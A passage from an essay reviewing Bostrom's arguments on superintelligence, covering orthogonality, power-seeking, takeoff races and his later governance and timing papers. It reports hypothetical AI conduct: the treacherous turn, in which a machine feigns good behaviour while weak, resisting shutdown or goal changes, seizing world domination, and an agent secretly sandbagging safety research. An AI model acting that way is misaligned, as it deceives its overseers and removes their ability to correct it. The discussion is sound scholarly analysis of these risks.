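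The substantive question is whether an agent can be very good at planning without having good judgement about goals. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents can exist with essentially any goal. His examples include AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that no real computer could run, and agents that are physically possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains what a critic would have to show. It compares a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake with one that makes them because someone pays it to. The thesis would be false if the first machine had to be less intelligent, for example because it could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are.

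Other critics accept that strange combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible but deny that they are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of arguing for a theoretical possibility and then relying on the much stronger claim that the two are almost unrelated. Bostrom restricts his thesis to what is logically possible in a footnote to the 2012 paper, but anyone making a forecast has to say which combinations are probable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, thinks that anyone who accepts a practical version of the thesis must stop regarding education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. This is a good objection to the claim that there is no relationship at all. It does not affect Bostrom's weaker thesis, since education might improve humans,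 who already share many values, without improving every possible mind.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect intelligence and values to be closely related. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the start and a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips is highly unrealistic. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact about evolution. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury or loyalty to its group, because it evolved, but he thinks a machine that did not evolve need not care about any of these. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how people make the machines. Language models are an intermediate case, since they did not evolve but learned from the writing of humans, who did.

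According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), language models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people state their goals. This is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would take a careless instruction literally. It does not refute the orthogonality thesis, because a system could understand morality without caring about it. But it makes design a more promising basis for prediction than it looked in 2014, when programmers seemed to have to write the goal in code. Goals may still generalize badly to new environments, and researchers still find current systems hard to interpret, so builders cannot simply look inside a machine to check which goal it has.

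Convergence also supports weaker forecasts than people sometimes draw from it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney interprets the claim that power is a convergent goal to mean that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals have a "default tendency" to seek it. Together with the orthogonality thesis, this suggests that nobody should be extremely confident, before deploying a highly capable agent, that it won't seek power, which is much weaker than predicting that it will. The goals that developers produce may be quite unlike most possible goals, so a forecast about a particular machine also needs evidence about its training.

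The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), reviewing the book, objected to its picture of a superintelligence as maximizing a fixed reward. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind continually reorganizes itself along with its environment. On this view, the future looks "wide-open, complex and uncertain". If Goertzel is right, so is much of Vinge's position, because people could not predict the machine's later goals from its builders' values or its present goals.

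Members of the reading group had a similar argument in *Superintelligence 9*. One expected a large increase in intelligence to change an agent's goals, and would not have minded if this happened to them. Another answered that an agent that wants something will refuse any improvement that would make it stop wanting it. This shows that the agent would try to keep its goals, but not that it would succeed. To succeed, it would have to predict how a more intelligent version of itself would behave, and Vinge doubted that humans could make that kind of prediction.

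## Control, competition and strategy

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom said very little about how a superintelligence might turn out badly. He wrote that its builders might give it values they had not intended, but that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made". In his view, if they made no such mistake, the machine would have their values.

Bostrom was already thinking about the danger of superintelligence in 1998. In an FAQ entry he drafted that August, he wrote that the "big question" was how to maximize the chances that superintelligences would benefit humans rather than harm them. He thought computer scientists would need help from economists, philosophers, military strategists and legislators to answer it, and that this might be the most important task the human species would ever face. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, which he revised on 19 September, he asked whether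 programmers could make a superintelligence good, whether one superintelligence could control another, and whether a superintelligence could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against manipulation.

The same paper gives the example of a machine that would reward itself instead of solving physics problems if it were convinced that "its human supervisors would not interfere". A machine that expected interference would have a reason to prevent it, but Bostrom did not draw that conclusion until later.

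Bostrom had seen the danger, though he gave it little weight in the comment. Hanson's word limit may explain why the passage is short, but not why Bostrom treated intended values as normal and unintended ones as the special case. He had no argument in 1998 about how likely a serious mistake was. The FAQ entry is weaker evidence of his own views than it looks, because he was drafting it as a shared statement for transhumanists.

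### The papers of 2002 to 2012

By 2002, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom counted badly programmed superintelligence among the "ways in which we could screw up badly and permanently". His example is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom gave the example of a machine that fills space with paperclip factories, and worried about a false utopia that gave people what they thought they wanted. He still concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology. *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent wars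 and arms races, but if it turned out to be bad, nobody would be left to correct it.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the danger no longer depends on one particular mistake. If agents with almost any final goal seek resources, even a machine that only calculates digits of pi may come into conflict with people.

### Catastrophe as the default outcome

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that catastrophe is the likely default. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Its final goal could be almost anything, and a meaningless goal is easier to program than a good one. Whatever the goal, it would probably seek more resources and resist being switched off. It could use the matter in human bodies and the land and energy people depend on, so it might wipe people out without being hostile to them.

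In 1998 Bostrom thought a bad outcome would require a serious mistake, but in *Superintelligence* he argues that someone must solve a hard technical problem in time for the outcome to be good. He thinks people will probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

Bostrom argues that passing tests before being given any power would be poor evidence that a machine has good goals. A machine with bad goals, if it understood its situation, would behave well for as long as it was weak. He calls its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn. The argument is strongest if machines become skilled at deception quickly. If they improve slowly, some should try to deceive people while they are still bad at it, which would warn developers.

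Stating the right goal is difficult because a machine may fulfil the words in a way nobody wanted. If the goal is to make people smile, it could paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. Its programmers could forbid that, but they would also have to anticipate every other unwanted method. The machine might pursue the goal as written even if it understood what they meant. Bostrom traces the difficulty to the hidden complexity of ordinary words. A programmer who wants to use "happiness" in a goal must eventually define it in terms a computer can process, and no philosopher has come close to doing that.

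Bostrom sorts the remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for instance by confining it, keeping it weak or shutting it down when it shows signs of danger. Motivation selection shapes its goals. Its builders might specify these directly, restrict its ambitions, or start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable. They might also have it work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This last approach resembles an end state on his 1997 list, in which present humans get what, on average, they want to want. He regards capability control as a temporary help at best, so he relies mainly on motivation selection.

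Developers now train AI agents instead of writing their goals in code, so an agent might misbehave without anyone having made an obvious mistake. For example, a laboratory might train an agent that secretly does worse work on safety research than on other research, with nobody able to trace this to a blunder.

Such a case would count against the 1998 view. One could reply that training a system by methods nobody fully understands is itself a serious mistake, but then the mistake is a normal part of building AI, and the word "presupposes" is no longer reassuring. The case would be much weaker evidence for the book's conclusion. The agent might have had ethical doubts about the work, which could come from values its developers wanted, and its behaviour would not show a stable goal that would lead a more capable system to seize power.

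### One leader or several

Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several independent, competing superintelligences, but he gave no reason. Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators, argued that a dominant AI might never appear. Vinge liked Nielsen's comparison with bacteria, which humans have never managed to dominate, and thought people and superhumans might coexist in the same way.

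Chapter 5 of the book supplies the missing reason. What matters is how long a takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it takes decades, several will probably go through it together, and at moderate speeds either could happen. Bostrom estimates typical head starts from six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

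| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
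| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The gap for the fusion bomb evidently runs to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a full two-stage weapon; its 1953 bomb had a weaker design. Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. A one-week takeoff would fit inside all six gaps, a one-year takeoff inside three, and a ten-year takeoff inside none. The table is therefore of very little help in judging moderate takeoffs.

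Even when projects overlap, one may end up far ahead of the other. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start finishes when its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The outcome depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is three months, the leader finishes just as the rival reaches the crossover. If it is one month, the rival is already two months past the crossover when the leader finishes.

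Bostrom accepts that followers normally narrow a leader's advantage by copying it, but he thinks an AI could keep its secrets better than a company, since it has no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

A lead does not guarantee world domination. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take over the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, the online reading group's discussion of the chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), one member thought the country could have done so if it had ignored moral constraints. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Bostrom responds to the historical case by arguing that human leaders are cautious and have scruples, whereas an AI might accept a gamble that no government would.

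The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised an economic objection in the same discussion. Even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and Christiano thought somebody was more likely to confiscate its assets than to lose a war to it. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. His figures depend on the project's budget, since one spending a hundred billion dollars a year would need only a hundredfold gain to match the billion-dollar team's 10,000-fold one.

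It is less clear whether a slower takeoff could have the same result. *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argued that it could, but its author withdrew support for the post in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* after finding an important flaw in a key argument. The difficulty for any such argument is that if AI speeds up all research, a six-month lead is worth more, but rivals can also use AI to catch up sooner. A report by the policy institute RAND examines when an early lead becomes lasting economic dominance and when the gains are only temporary.

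Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that it is currently unclear which leading developer is ahead and that any lead amounts to a small number of months. Outsiders can compare only released models, so they may miss a larger lead inside a laboratory. Still, a lead of a few months is at the short end of Bostrom's table, and a project with such a lead could pull away only if the explosive phase took weeks or if rivals suddenly lost the ability to copy it.

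### Races and the order of technologies

If several projects are close, each has a reason to take risks. Vinge described this in 1998 in his reply to Anders Sandberg. He imagined two states with military programs, both convinced that whoever achieved superintelligence first would win for good. As they spied on each other, the race would shrink to a few final hours in which they took very big chances. He thought a hard takeoff during an arms race "might be a real extinction event". Bostrom does not discuss races in his comment from the same symposium.

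*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

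Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The rival can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore afford to raise its own safety only until these are equal, at

*s* = Δ/*e*

or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, the chance falls to 60%. The paper also finds that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which is awkward for anyone who expects openness to calm a race.

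Belief in a decisive strategic advantage can itself start a race. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines the argument that the United States must develop powerful AI before China does, and points out that this argument assumes AI could give a superpower such an advantage. Both countries have a strong reason to cut corners if that assumption is true. Otherwise, coming second is less terrible and there is less reason to hurry.

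In 2014 Bostrom's remedy is cooperation, which he thinks would reduce haste, allow more investment in safety and spread the benefits. Under his common good principle, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could commit early, for example by promising to share any profits above a very large sum. Such a promise costs little while no company expects to make that much, but for the same reason it is hard to know whether a company would keep it.

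He also recommends differential technological development, a principle from his 2002 paper that means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. In 1998 he left open whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would come first and asked only what would follow in each case. In the book, he asks which order would be safer. He prefers superintelligence first, because it could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. This does not mean that superintelligence should come soon, since a later arrival would leave more time to work out how to control it.

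### Bostrom's later strategic papers

The value of delay depends on whose interests count. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom noted that the long-term case for openness may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to count future generations equally. His recent papers concentrate on more immediate choices, although *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) is about whether AI developers should respect norms that other powerful beings in the cosmos may share.

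In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security) under government regulation, while investors worldwide buy their shares. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. This would give rival states a stake in the companies' success and less reason to race against them. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies.

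Bostrom argues that world share ownership is fairer than a national project. An American project would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts such a project at 0.96 and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. The comparison also describes the distribution of profits better than the distribution of control, since a few large shareholders may decide what a company builds. He takes no position on whether one leading company would be better than several. In a preamble to the paper, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

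*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has been more controversial. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence cured ageing, they might have 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then lengthen their lives on average if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

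Waiting may be better still if safety research reduces the risk. In the basic model, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if people launch now, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets these at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, it is more than nine years. Bostrom expects research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment. His phrase for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

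Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom did not intend the paper as a complete case. In an introductory note to the online version, he explains that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimize existential risk, but left this out for length. The omission matters because, if all the people who might live in future count, a delay of decades does little harm compared with extinction. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper to show that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. His 2014 book already had a short section on why concern for existing people favours speed.

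Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its head start on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement powers and ends on its own when a rival catches up. With leads of only a few months, it would not last long. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.
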